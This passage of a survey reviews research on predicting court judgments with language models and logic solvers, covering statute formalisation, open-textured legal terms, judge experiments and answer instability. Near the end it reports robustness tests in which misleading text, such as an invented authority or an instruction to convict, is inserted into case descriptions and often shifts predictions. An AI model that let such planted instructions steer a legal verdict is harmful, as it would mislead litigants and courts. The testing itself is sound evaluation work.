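In the deposit case, a model might write `list_in_time` in the rule and `timely_list` in the facts. If the program then treats `list_in_time` as false because no fact has that name, a landlord who sent the list on day 28 would owe 2,000. When the researchers gave the models all the names the models had already used, the models reused them more often but in the wrong places.

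The study also left out priorities between rules, such as r2 > r1 in the deposit case, because the passages contained few of them.

The score of 36 matched rules out of 52 should be judged against the agreement between human coders, which is also low. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders formalised the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Working independently, the coders agreed on about 3% of the rules, even when differently worded rules with the same meaning counted as a match. After they settled on a common set of terms, they agreed on 26% to 53%. A formalisation is an interpretation of the law, and only a court can give an authoritative one. The scoring is also strict, since a model loses marks for a justified rule that the experts left out. A solver can show with certainty what follows from one reading of the statute, but a second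 coder might have produced a different one.

### Prosecution, defence and Z3

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4L, called L4M in its first version, which uses a solver to predict Chinese criminal judgments. A language model first translates the criminal code and the official interpretations into formulas. The researchers test the formulas on real cases and repair them when the results differ greatly from what the courts decided. This catches translation errors, but it may also fit the formulas to court practice where practice departs from the written law.

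The system then handles each defendant separately. One language model acts as the prosecutor and is told to maximise the chance of conviction, while another acts as the defence lawyer and aims for acquittal. Both read the same description, list the facts and propose the articles that apply. Another model translates their lists into formulas, and Z3, a solver from Microsoft, checks whether the formulas can all be true together. For instance, "the weight is 6 grams" and "the weight is more than 20 grams" cannot both be true, so Z3 would reject a clause that requires more than 20 grams. If Z3 rejects everything, it returns the conflicting statements and the translating model revises its formulas. Finally, a judge model writes the verdict and chooses a sentence within the range Z3 allows, using similar cases as a guide.

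Chen, Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a man who sold the drug MDMA for 1,000 yuan and later surrendered. Z3 rules out the clauses for larger quantities, which leaves a maximum of three years. A model without this help suggested two years, while L4L came closer to the actual sentence of around one year. But the case summary gives the quantity as 10 grams, while both the prosecutor model and the defence model list 6. This does not matter here because both figures are below the 20-gram threshold. If the figures had been 26 and 16, the discrepancy would have changed the sentencing range, and Z3 could not have detected it.

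Z3 accepts a clause if the facts are compatible with it, whereas a court applies a clause only if the facts establish it. L4L tries the clauses from most to least severe and takes the first one that Z3 accepts, so if the weight of the drugs were missing, L4L would choose the harshest clause. L4L reduces this risk by filling gaps with default values, but these defaults are also legal choices. For example, one of them treats a drug dealer of unknown age as an adult.

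The table shows how the system performed on LeCaRDv2, a collection of Chinese criminal cases, when the researchers removed parts of it. General provisions are those that apply to any offence, such as the rules on accomplices and surrender:

| Version | General provisions (F1) | Provisions on specific offences (F1) | Sentencing error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39.1 | 79.0 | 8.3 |
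| Without the defence model | 37.9 | 69.6 | 13.0 |
| Without the solver step | 25.3 | 61.0 | 20.9 |
| Without the judge model | 39.1 | 79.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 31.1 | 75.5 | 8.8 |

In the last row, GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt did better than L4L without its solver, although L4L's language models are also GPT-5.2. The solver step therefore seems less essential than the other rows suggest. The prosecution and defence models apparently introduce many errors, which Z3 removes. Compared with the plain prompt, the whole system gains eight points on general provisions and 3.5 on offences, but it improves predicted sentences by only half a month. On a second collection, LEEC, it gained 6.4 and 1.7 points.

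Most of the gain comes from rejecting articles that do not apply. On offences in LeCaRDv2, 81% of the provisions L4L cited were right, compared with 71% for GPT-5.2, but L4L found 77% of the applicable provisions, while GPT-5.2 found 81%. Chen, Cai and colleagues consider this caution appropriate for criminal law, where applying the wrong article is worse than missing one. They also changed a legally relevant fact in short case descriptions and checked whether the predicted general provisions changed accordingly. L4L got 62.6% of the changes right, and GPT-5.2 got 59.6%.

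A language model writes the verdict, so the solver's guarantee doesn't cover it. On LeCaRDv2, this judge model followed the solver's result in 94.6% of cases, and in the rest the final answer did not follow from the formal derivation. Each case also takes about ten language model calls, nearly two minutes and eight US cents.

### Logical rules without a solver

*RLJP* uses logical notation but no solver. It learns its rules from past cases in the Chinese data, along with the text of the articles. For each article and charge, a language model reads three cases with that result and lists what they have in common, such as the type of offender, the conduct, the harm and the state of mind. It then writes the list as a rule in first-order logic, which has variables for people and things and symbols for "all" (∀) and "some" (∃). A rule for theft might look like this:

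∀x ∀y (Takes(x, y) ∧ BelongsToAnother(y) ∧ Secretly(x, y) ∧ IntendsToKeep(x, y) → Theft(x))

In words, anyone who secretly takes something that belongs to another person and intends to keep it commits theft.

The system then refines each rule by testing whether a language model can use it to tell cases with the rule's result from the most similar cases with a different result. GPT-4o reads the right and wrong answers, identifies which parts of the rule helped and which misled, and writes a new version. The system continues from the best-scoring version so far until the rule is good enough or the attempts run out. To predict the result of a new case, BERT shortlists ten possible results, and a Chinese version of Llama 3 checks the facts against the rule for each one, reasoning step by step, but nothing ensures that it applies the rules correctly.

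These are the accuracy scores on CAIL2018:

| Version | Article | Charge | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.3% | 96.0% | 54.7% |
| Without refining the rules | 85.9% | 83.1% | 39.7% |
| Without any rules | 18.9% | 82.4% | 28.1% |
| Without BERT's shortlist | 37.3% | 45.6% | 17.5% |
| BERT alone | 82.8% | 89.1% | 40.0% |

The refined rules account for a large gain over BERT on prison terms and a moderate one on charges. Unrefined rules did no better than BERT on either, so the quiz matters as much as the logic. The shortlist matters even more, because without it the system did far worse than BERT. The researchers did not test the same rules in plain Chinese, so the gain may come from knowing what separates two similar charges, and the logical notation may add nothing.

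Some of the figures are questionable. The main results give the full system 88.1% on articles, below both the 91.3% in the table and the 91.1% scored by D-LADAN, a later version of LADAN. One competing system scored 87.1% on articles but only 5.0% on charges. Articles and charges are so closely linked in Chinese law that something must have gone wrong when the researchers ran that system. BERT is therefore the safer comparison.

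### Writing the program for each case

*DeonticBench* tests the full division of labour, in which a model receives the text of the rules and a case and translates both into Prolog. It has 6,232 problems: 5,314 yes-or-no questions on US housing law, 376 on federal tax, 300 on airline baggage fees and 242 on immigration appeals. Models either answer directly or write a program, with or without worked examples. A program that does not run or prints no usable answer counts as wrong.

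The published scores are for a small set of hard problems. On 35 tax calculations, the best general-purpose model was OpenAI's o3, which got 44.4% right by writing Prolog without examples. GPT-5.2-Codex, a model that specialises in programming, reached 45.8%. The table compares direct answers with Prolog programs written without examples, using accuracy for tax and macro-F1 out of 100 for the 28 immigration appeals:

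| Model | Tax, direct | Tax, Prolog | Appeals, direct | Appeals, Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 33.5 | 44.4 | 52.6 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 15.9 | 44.0 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 20.7 | 27.6 | 58.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 41.2 | 21.9 | 7.2 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 30.5 | 0.9 | 45.9 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 32.1 | 8.7 | 53.1 | 35.8 |

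Using Prolog improved the results of OpenAI's reasoning models on tax and worsened those of the other models. On the immigration appeals, six of the eight general-purpose models in the study did better when they answered directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, scoring only 7.2 on its direct answers. Half of the appeals succeeded, so guessing would score around 50, and the scoring program probably could not read most of Claude's direct answers.

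All of these differences are uncertain. The researchers estimate that o3's true figure lies between about 29% and 60% where it scored 44.4%, and between 20% and 49% where it scored 33.5%. For the appeals, the ranges extend about 18 points in either direction.

The choice of hard problems also puts Prolog at a disadvantage. The researchers had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two programs for every problem, and a problem could enter the hard set only if at least one of the six programs failed. Reviewers then removed noisy or ambiguous problems. Prolog's scores are therefore much lower than they would be on ordinary problems, whereas problems were not selected for failures by direct answers. Even so, Prolog beat direct answers for every general-purpose model on the housing questions, though no model scored above 47 out of 100 there.

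Worked examples made the biggest difference on baggage fees. With examples, o3's programs were right 90.8% of the time, compared with 18.5% without them and 37.8% for its direct answers. The airline's rules are the same in every problem, so an example probably gave the model a correct translation to reuse. The tax statute is also the same in every problem, but examples lowered o3's accuracy there to 15.2%, perhaps because each question depends on different sections.

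The immigration appeals come closest to judgment prediction. The US office that hears them had already decided these cases, and GPT-5 mini summarised the facts of each one from the decision itself, with people revising the results. The task is therefore categorisation, with the usual risk that the summaries leak the outcome. The law often requires the office to weigh several factors, but a program has to reduce each factor to a condition that is either met or not. A model that answers directly can weigh them, although nobody can check how it did so.

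When three OpenAI models failed a hard problem on every attempt, the researchers compared their programs with a reference program. In the housing questions, the models applied the wrong rule in more than 90% of these failures. In the tax calculations without examples, 52% of the failures came from a wrong fact, such as a taxpayer's filing status, and 35% from a wrong rule. Programming errors were rare there, but they caused 23% of the failures in the immigration appeals without examples and 42% with examples. A solver catches some programming errors because the program crashes, but it cannot detect a wrong filing status.

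Models failed to give a usable answer more often when they wrote Prolog than when they replied directly, but they gave wrong answers less often. A program that fails visibly may be more useful than its accuracy score suggests to a tax office that can pass difficult files to a person.

The researchers kept a reference program if it ran without warnings and gave the correct answer, and experts checked only samples. A program with a wrong rule, such as `Day < 30`, could therefore be kept if it still gave the correct answer.

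### Searching the statute as a file

Many of those failures came from choosing the wrong rule, which suggests that finding the right passage is a large part of the problem. The experiment by Dou and colleagues, in which models search the statute as a file, tests this. These are the results for one of the search programs, Terminus-KIRA, again with accuracy for tax and macro-F1 out of 100 for appeals:

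| Model | Tax, statute in prompt | Tax, searching | Appeals, statute in prompt | Appeals, searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 60 | 78 | 71 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53 | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 20 | 78 | 76 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34 | 11 | 48 | 72 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that searching helps strong models and harms weak ones. This holds for tax, where the largest Qwen model gained almost as much as GPT-5.2 and the two smaller Qwen models did worse. But the smallest model improved greatly on the appeals, where the statutes are short. Its loss on tax also depended on the search program. With Anthropic's Claude Code, it scored 37%, slightly better than with the statute in the prompt.

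Time limits explain part of the losses. A run that gave no answer within ten minutes counted as wrong. With Terminus-KIRA, a quarter of the runs by Qwen and other open models timed out, compared with fewer than 2% for OpenAI and Anthropic models. Some of the low scores therefore reflect a model's speed, and a user who could wait half an hour might get better results.

The two studies also report different baselines. When GPT-5.1 answered the hard tax problems directly, it scored 16% in *DeonticBench* and 54% in the follow-up. Some difference in setup must have affected the score more than most of the methods being compared did. In the follow-up, GPT-5.1 rose to 69% with searching, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 36% to 54%.

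The search programs also let a model run Python, so some of the improvement on tax may come from more accurate arithmetic. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with Terminus-KIRA on yes-or-no tax questions, which need less arithmetic. The models still decided for themselves which rules applied and how, so these gains do not measure the effect of a solver. Dou and colleagues did not test a model that searches for the right provision and then writes it in Prolog.

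## Where do written rules stop deciding cases?

A system can find the right provision, translate it into logic correctly and still leave open who wins, because the words of the provision may not settle whether it covers the facts. Two lawyers can then reach opposite answers without either making an error of logic. The judge has to choose between those answers, and judges differ in which they choose. In such cases, predicting the court's decision is a different task from applying the law, and experiments on judges and language models show how much the answers can differ.

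### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the unclear ones its penumbra. He later named this feature of legal language "open texture". He thought no drafter could remove it, because legislators have to use general words and cannot foresee every combination of facts.

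The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied that even the core cases are less certain than they seem. In his example, a town wants to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but few people would apply the ban to it, because they have some idea of what the ban is for. A program that applies the ban to the fact `vehicle(truck)` would validly derive that the memorial is forbidden.

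Language models reproduce ordinary usage fairly well. In research that Posner and Saran review, Engel and McAdams asked GPT whether objects such as bicycles and skateboards are vehicles, and its answers matched people's reasonably well. Arbel and Hoffman used models to measure how well different events fit the word "flood" in an insurance contract, and "heavy rainfall" fitted better than "burst pipe". Such measurements are good evidence of how people speak, but a court still has to decide how close a fit is enough. The measurements also leave out the rule's purpose, which Fuller argued courts must consider.

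### Damage or ordinary wear

The outcome of the deposit case can also depend on an open-textured term. Suppose the landlord sent his list on day 28, which is in time, and kept the 1,000. The only item on the list is a scratch that the tenant's chair left on a wooden floor. Whether he was entitled to keep the money depends on whether the scratch is "damage" or ordinary wear from living there, and the invented statute does not define damage.

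The landlord's lawyer could add a defeasible rule to the formal version of the statute:

d1: scratch ⇒ damage

The tenant's lawyer could add these rules instead:

d2: scratch from normal use ⇒ ordinary wear

d3: ordinary wear → not damage

With d1, the permission to keep the deposit applies and the landlord owes nothing. With d2 and d3, the permission does not apply, so he broke his duty to return the money and owes 2,000. Both programs are consistent, and a solver would derive both results correctly.

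Putting both lawyers' rules into one program favors the tenant. The rules conflict and neither has priority, so the program concludes neither that there was damage nor that there was none. The landlord's permission requires damage, so it fails, and the program reports a debt of 2,000. The tenant wins only because the landlord's exception has "damage" as a condition. A court may reason this way about a missing date, where the burden of proof decides. Here the parties agree about the scratch but disagree about what a word means, and judges normally have to answer that question themselves.

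A programmer could settle which scratches count as damage by including only those deeper than one millimetre. The program would then always give an answer, but the programmer, rather than a legislature, would have chosen the threshold.

### Rules and standards

Legislators can choose how much to leave open. A rule such as "within 30 days" fixes in advance what counts as on time, while a standard such as "within a reasonable time" leaves the judge to decide afterwards from the circumstances. A landlord who sends a list on day 35 is late under the rule, even if he spent the month in hospital. Under the standard, a judge might accept his list as on time but not that of a landlord who simply forgot. The rule is predictable but sometimes harsh. The standard avoids the harsh results, but a landlord cannot be sure beforehand what a judge will consider reasonable.

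A solver can apply a numerical rule by comparing two numbers. For a standard such as "reasonable", somebody must first decide whether the facts meet it and enter the answer, so the program checks everything except the point in dispute. The Dutch bankruptcy program handled "voluntary" this way.

Language models could supply such inputs, but they are weakest where the law is most open to interpretation. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and Satoh tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in NLL2FR's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (2025), a volume on turning legal texts into formulas. They chose eight factors that matter in disputes over trade secrets, such as whether the owner took "sufficient" security measures, and another eight from credit card applications. The models wrote short case descriptions containing some of the factors, and the researchers then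 asked them which ones were present. The models tended to do well on concrete factors, such as those a contract establishes, and badly on complex ones that depend on context. Real cases are probably harder, because nobody writes them to contain a chosen list of factors. *When Legal Articles Resist Formalisation*, by van Leeuwen, Zbiegień and Steging in the same volume, also concerns this difficulty.

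### Precedents that conflict

Courts often settle the meaning of an open word by following earlier decisions. Rotolo and colleagues summarise the philosopher John Horty's formal test of when an earlier decision controls a new case. Each case has features that favour one side or the other. If the new case has all the features that favoured the earlier winner, and no extra features that favour the other side, a different result would be inconsistent with the earlier decision.

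Suppose one court held that a deep scratch was damage, even though the tenant had lived in the flat for ten years. Another tenant, also after ten years, leaves a deep scratch that crosses several floorboards. The new case has everything that favoured the landlord in the old one and more, so the scratch must count as damage. But if a different court has already ruled that a deep scratch across several boards after ten years was ordinary wear, any ruling in the new case contradicts one of the two decisions.

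The standard version of this theory assumes that past decisions never conflict like this. Rotolo and colleagues call this unrealistic, and they also reject the assumption that lawyers always know which side a feature favours. Their system uses a deontic logic that can work with conflicting and incomplete information, and it represents each decision as a chain of rules leading from the facts to the parties' duties. Earlier systems linked the features directly to the winner, which loses information. For example, one court may order a landlord to pay because the scratch was ordinary wear, and another because the list was late. Both decisions would be labelled "tenant wins", but only the one about wear helps decide the next case about a scratch.

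A logic can still draw conclusions when precedents conflict, and it can identify exactly where they do. To choose between them, it needs a ranking, such as one that puts a higher court's decision first. If two courts of equal rank disagreed recently, there may be no ranking until a higher court rules. A predictor trained on past cases can still choose by learning how often each view wins, but that frequency is not a legal reason for either view.

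### Holmes's prophecy and Hart's scorer

If the law consists of "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact", as Holmes held, a predictor should try to forecast what the courts would do in such a case. Holmes advised readers to look at the law as a bad man would, caring only about what will happen to him. If seven in ten judges would call the scratch damage, the law, to the bad man, is a 70% chance that the landlord keeps the deposit. On this view, anyone who could forecast the courts perfectly would know everything there is to know about the law.

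Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a judge needs a reason for her ruling, and a prediction of that ruling cannot be the reason. He compared a court to the scorer in a game. The scorer's rulings are final, but he is supposed to apply the scoring rule, and players who keep their own count apply the same rule rather than predict his rulings. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, he could never be wrong. But he can misapply the scoring rule, and a court can likewise make a mistaken decision that is still final.

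Judgment datasets treat the court's decision as the correct answer, as Holmes would. If Hart is right, some of the errors that researchers count against a system are the court's. But Hart accepted that in the penumbra a judge must make a choice that the rules do not dictate. In those cases the system's answer and the court's may both be legally acceptable, and the system is plainly wrong only as a forecast of what the court did.

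Legal formalists and realists disagree about whether doctrine determines what judges decide. A formalist would therefore give a predictor the law, while a realist would give it the judge's record, because policy, morality and sympathy also influence judges.

### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military chief had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. They varied whether the precedent in the file required this proof and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times.

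GPT-4o, law students and judges differed most when the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and law students did so 91% of the time, but only 40% of the judges did. When the precedent was the same but the defendant was unsympathetic, more than 90% of each group upheld it.

These results don't show that the judges broke the law. The precedent was only persuasive, so they were free to reject it, and Posner and Saran concede that a judge might treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's intent. Oddly, when the defendant was sympathetic, the 31 judges in the sample upheld the conviction more often if the precedent favoured reversing it.

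Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When asked how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted 18 votes to uphold in three of the combinations and 17 in the fourth. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should consider sympathy too, it mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed it. They also gave it Fuller's 1949 story about trapped cave explorers who kill and eat a companion, in which five fictional judges disagree about whether this was murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of those judges would uphold the war crimes conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But when it had to adopt each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. In its "realist" opinion, it used policy arguments to defend the precedent.

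Sympathy for the defendant affected GPT-4o's decisions under only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran think this prompt brought GPT-4o closer to the judges. But by their own description, it made GPT-4o more likely to endorse the sympathetic defendant's conviction, the opposite of what the judges did. In 12 of 14 further tests with other models and settings, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

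Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o cannot be a better judge than professional judges, because it decided the way students did and few people would prefer students as judges. They assume that experience made the judges better at the task in the experiment, which is the point in dispute. Students might be better at applying one precedent to one question and worse at almost everything else a judge does.

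A formalist could point to a study of bail in New York, which Posner and Saran also discuss. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would flee. Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that a statistical model predicted this much better than the judges, and that using it could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The model did better partly because many judges also considered the seriousness of the charge and public safety. A formalist would say those judges were undermining the statute, while a realist might say they were softening one that left out something the public cares about.

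### Kansas or Nebraska

Few judges ever hear a war crimes appeal, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, also repeated an experiment in which Klerman and Spamann had given 61 US federal judges a routine question. A passenger is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Nebraska law allows the full amount, but Kansas law capped it at $250,000 when the judges took part. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

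Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard that the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived at the time. The accident always happened in one state while both people lived in the other, so the rule and the standard always led to different laws. The experimenters also varied which person was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. That gave eight versions of the case, and GPT-5 decided each one 25 times.

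| Court | Accident in | Both lived in | Designated answer | Judges who gave it | GPT-5 runs that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska, $750,000 | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas, $250,000 | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska, $750,000 | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas, $250,000 | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

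GPT-5 gave the designated answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it in 32 of 61 cases, or 52%. Sympathy had no significant effect on either.

The judges followed the law more often under the rule (10 of 13) than under the standard (22 of 48), as legal theory would predict. But the experiment cannot show that the form of the law caused this, because the two states' laws also differ in content. A judge inclined to apply the law of the place of the accident would follow Wyoming's rule and depart from South Dakota's standard, even if both were rules. To separate the two effects, the experimenters would also need a fixed rule that selects the law of the shared home and a standard that favors the law of the place of the accident. With only 13 judges in the Wyoming group, the difference could also be due to chance.

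Posner and Saran suspect that the judges disliked the cap. The file described the passenger's injuries in gruesome detail, and the cap would have cut her award by two-thirds. The judges chose Nebraska law in 23 of the 33 cases where it was the designated answer (70%) and in 19 of the 28 where it was not (68%), so the designated answer made almost no difference. A judge can dislike the cap without sympathizing with the passenger, since she can want full compensation even for someone she dislikes. Both Wyoming judges who avoided the cap relied on a public policy exception, so even the fixed rule let judges avoid it. Posner and Saran add that the sample is too small to establish that judges are biased against caps.

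Posner and Saran also question whether the judges' departures were errors. South Dakota's test tells the judge to consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. A comment that the state's courts have adopted makes the shared home the likely answer on damages, but not the only one. If they are right that the test leaves room for other answers, all 26 departures in South Dakota may have been legitimate uses of discretion. The judges would then have decided lawfully in 58 of the 61 cases.

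That figure is too generous. In 14 of the 26 departures, the judge's opinion made the same timing mistake: it considered where the parties lived after the accident instead of where they lived when it happened. About half of the departures therefore look like errors, and the rest could be discretion.

GPT-5's perfect score also needs careful interpretation. If the standard allows more than one answer, 100 identical answers in South Dakota show that GPT-5 applied it as a rule. Posner and Saran acknowledge that repeated runs of one model are not like a group of independent judges. GPT-5 could have been trained on Klerman and Spamann's experiment, which was published in 2024, but it could not identify the source of the materials and sometimes attributed them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

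Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and GPT-4o scored 90%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always applied the law of the shared home, even under Wyoming's rule. GPT-4o departed from the rule only in South Dakota, where it avoided the cap 21 times. Seven of those 21 opinions mentioned the cap as a reason, but none of the 17 judges who made the same choice mentioned it.

### One judge at a time

If judges answer open questions in their own ways, a model that learns one judge's habits should predict that judge better than one that learns the average across judges. In *The Judge Variable*, Guillaume Zambrano tested this on 18,937 French appeal court rulings about where a child should live after the parents separate. The Civil Code lists factors a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but does not rank them, so the law works like a standard.

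Zambrano trained one model for each of the 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. French law forbids profiling named judges, so he replaced their names with words from a dictionary. A language model extracted facts from each judgment, including what each parent requested, any history of abuse and who lived near the school. He then used three standard statistical methods to predict whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both.

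On each judge's own cases, that judge's model did better than the general model for all 13 judges with one method, and for 9 of 13 with each of the other two. With the first method, the judges' models led by an average of about five points of macro-F1. This supports the realists, but less firmly than Zambrano suggests. His best result was a score of 92.85 for one judge, compared with the general model's best of 82.63 on its own test cases, but that judge's test set had only 63 rulings. After a small change to the balance of outcomes in training, the general model did better on those same rulings, scoring 88.59 while the judge's model scored 86.54.

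Siblings in the data may also have inflated the judge-specific models' scores. Each ruling concerns one child, and many cases involve several children. The test sets contain almost exactly a fifth of each judge's rulings, so Zambrano probably split the data by child rather than by family. A judge's model could then train on one child's ruling and be tested on a sibling's, with the same parents and usually the same result. The general model would not have this advantage, because it never trained on that judge's families.

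The facts also came from the judgments, and one of them, whether each parent was fit, is partly the judge's own conclusion. Zambrano checked the extracted outcomes against 500 hand-labelled rulings but did not check the extracted facts. The judges' models may therefore have partly learned how a judge writes.

The most useful information was what the parents had requested and what the child wanted. With one method, removing it lowered the general model's score from 79 to 61. French judges are not allowed to grant what nobody has requested, so part of this information's predictive power comes from a rule that binds every judge, which gives the formalists some support.

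The individual judge's effect probably depends on how much the law leaves open and how the court works. Zambrano cites a study by Medvedeva and colleagues that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. In the US civil lawsuits that Lera and colleagues studied, the judge's identity added little.

### Right about the law, wrong about the court

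The results for the 61 federal judges make it possible to score one system against both targets. The table compares GPT-5 with an imaginary program that always outputs "Nebraska":

| System | Agrees with the designated law | Agrees with the judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 52% |
| Always "Nebraska" | 54% | 69% |

The imaginary program contains no law, yet it is the better predictor of these judges. It has the advantage of hindsight, so it might do worse with 61 new judges. Zambrano's models are a more serious example of prediction without law. They never received the text of the Civil Code, so a high score shows that they matched the judges, not that they or the judges applied the Code correctly.

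Which system is more useful depends on who is asking. Suppose that the accident happened in Nebraska, both people lived in Kansas and the case is in South Dakota. The designated law gives the passenger $250,000, but 17 of the 23 judges who had this version chose the law that gives her $750,000. If real judges decided the same way, her average award would be:

(17/23) × 750,000 + (6/23) × 250,000 ≈ 620,000

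If the driver's insurer offers her $400,000 to settle, GPT-5's answer suggests taking it, while the judges' record suggests holding out for more. A judge who hears the case still has to decide which state has the most significant relationship to it.

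## Do like cases get like predictions?

A legal judgment prediction system can treat like cases differently in three ways. Someone could enter the facts of the deposit case twice and get 2,000 the first time and nothing the second. The answer could change with the tenant's name, which has no legal significance. Or the system could make more mistakes, or worse ones, about some groups of tenants than about others. Each failure needs its own test, because a program that always outputs "the landlord wins" would pass the first two tests but be wrong about every tenant with a good claim.

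### The same question twenty times

GPT-5 gave the same answer every time it decided a given version of the Kansas and Nebraska case, but older models were much less consistent on harder questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, and changed the names so that the models would be less likely to recognise the case.

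The researchers asked each of three models every question 20 times. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if it did not name the same winner all 20 times.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
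| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

This definition is strict. If a model names the same party 95% of the time, the chance that 20 runs all agree is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it would usually count as unstable. GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions on which only one or two runs differed. But even one differing run in 20 would mean that one litigant in 20 got the opposite answer to everyone else with the same case.

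The companies run these models on their own servers, so outsiders can only guess why the answers vary. One possible cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so servers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals.

A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in either. The answers differed only in the weight they gave to the arguments. In one case, the result depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was broader than necessary, and each of the three models sometimes answered yes and sometimes no.

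The three models mostly gave unstable answers to different questions, and all three were unstable on only 24 of the 500. Most of the instability therefore reflects the model rather than the case, so an unstable answer is not a reliable sign that a case is close.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. Claude was by far the most consistent of the three models, but it agreed with the courts no more often than GPT-4o. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested newer models on 30 items from ten contracts, collecting twelve answers to each item. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on 25 items, and four of those 25 answers were wrong.

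A good average can also hide inconsistent predictions. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two chatbots' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, at temperature zero. It changed its verdict at least once on ten of the prompts, but the same chatbot won overall every time. A judgment predictor could likewise have a reproducible accuracy score and still give the same litigant different answers on different days.

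### Which changes should alter the result?

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, sort changes to a criminal case by whether they ought to alter the outcome:

| What changes | Example | Should the result change? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attributes | The defendant's gender, ethnicity or wealth | No |
| Wording | The same facts in a different order | No |
| Misleading law | A similar article that does not apply, or an invented one | No |
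| Pressure on the system | An irrelevant expert opinion, or an instruction to convict | No |
| Elements of the offence | A larger amount or a more serious injury | Yes |
| State of mind | Negligence instead of intent | Yes |
| Exceptions and conditions | Self-defence, surrender or an earlier conviction | Yes |
| The line between similar offences | Deception instead of secret taking | Yes |

For the "yes" rows, a tester has to work out the correct result for each altered case. An increase from 6 to 8 grams of a drug, for example, changes nothing if the next threshold is 10 grams.

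For changes to a case that should not matter, the score is invariance, the share of cases in which the prediction stays the same. For changes that should matter, one score is the share of altered cases in which the system lists exactly the right articles. Another, change alignment, has two definitions. The formula in the main text counts any change of prediction as a success, so a system would get credit for switching from theft to arson even if arson were wrong. The stricter version in the appendix compares the prediction with the new correct articles.

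The researchers tested LexGuard, which appears to be the solver-based system L4L under a new name, since its design and its scores on LeCaRDv2 are the same. They compared it with GPT-5.2 alone:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with worked examples | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right articles after a change that matters | 69% | 74% | 77% |
| Same prediction after the addition of misleading text | 6% | 7% | 26% |
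| Exactly the right choice among similar articles | 59% | 63% | 89% |

LexGuard's clearest advantage is telling similar offences apart. It beat a prompt with worked examples by only three points on changes that matter. Misleading text, such as an invented authority or an instruction to reach a particular verdict, changed its predictions in about three-quarters of cases.

The misleading text may not have caused all of these changes. Cases in this field often involve several articles, and a difference in any one of them counts as a change. A model might list different articles even if it received the original case twice. A tester has to measure how often that happens, then check how much more often the prediction changes when the misleading text is there.

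Chen and colleagues include gender and ethnicity among the attributes that should not matter, but they publish no separate results for either. They report a lower "bias magnitude" for LexGuard (0.02) than for GPT-5.2 (0.09), but this figure compares performance across kinds of factual change, not across groups of people.

### Changing the parties

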